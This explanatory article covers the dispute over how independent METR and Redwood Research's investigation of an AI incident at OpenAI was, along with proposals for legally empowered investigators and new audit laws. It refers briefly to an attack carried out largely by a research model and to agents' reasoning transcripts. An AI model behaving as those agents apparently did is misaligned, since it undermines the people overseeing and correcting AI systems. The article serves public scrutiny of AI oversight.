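Officials who distrust a company's account may turn to outside investigators, but people disagree about how far to trust investigators the company invited. OpenAI calls the study by METR and Redwood Research independent. Critics dispute this because OpenAI set the scope, could remove material from the report and can decide whether to invite the same people again. Some want a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, to investigate AI companies. Once an incident was serious enough, a company would not be able to refuse it access.

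The critics can point to specific limits. METR could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack, although OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

In its defence, METR says that it took no payment except the computing credit, that OpenAI agreed from the start to let it describe the terms, and that it notes any important deletions in its report. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

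The two return visits support both sides. OpenAI offered them after METR pointed out gaps in its data, and they led to a much better report. But a less willing company could have stopped after the first visit. Even if METR's findings are entirely honest, OpenAI controlled how much METR could find.

METR's investigation at OpenAI fell short of the standard it had proposed. On 28 July, the day before its staff arrived, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. Outsiders would run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI, METR interviewed staff and got most of the transcripts, but it could run only one of the two models, and its remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

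New laws go part of the way towards access without an invitation. Two California laws signed in September 2026 set up a framework for independent assessments of AI and a register of auditors, with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But checking whether a company complies with the law is different from investigating an accident. The EU's AI Office can inspect some AI systems remotely and on site, which comes closer to what the critics want.

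Inspectors with legal powers would still need the skills and computing power to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. An invited team can also start quickly, as METR's did about a week after OpenAI announced its involvement. Officials will probably keep relying on such teams for early answers, but they would need a legal right of access to obtain anything a company had chosen to leave out.
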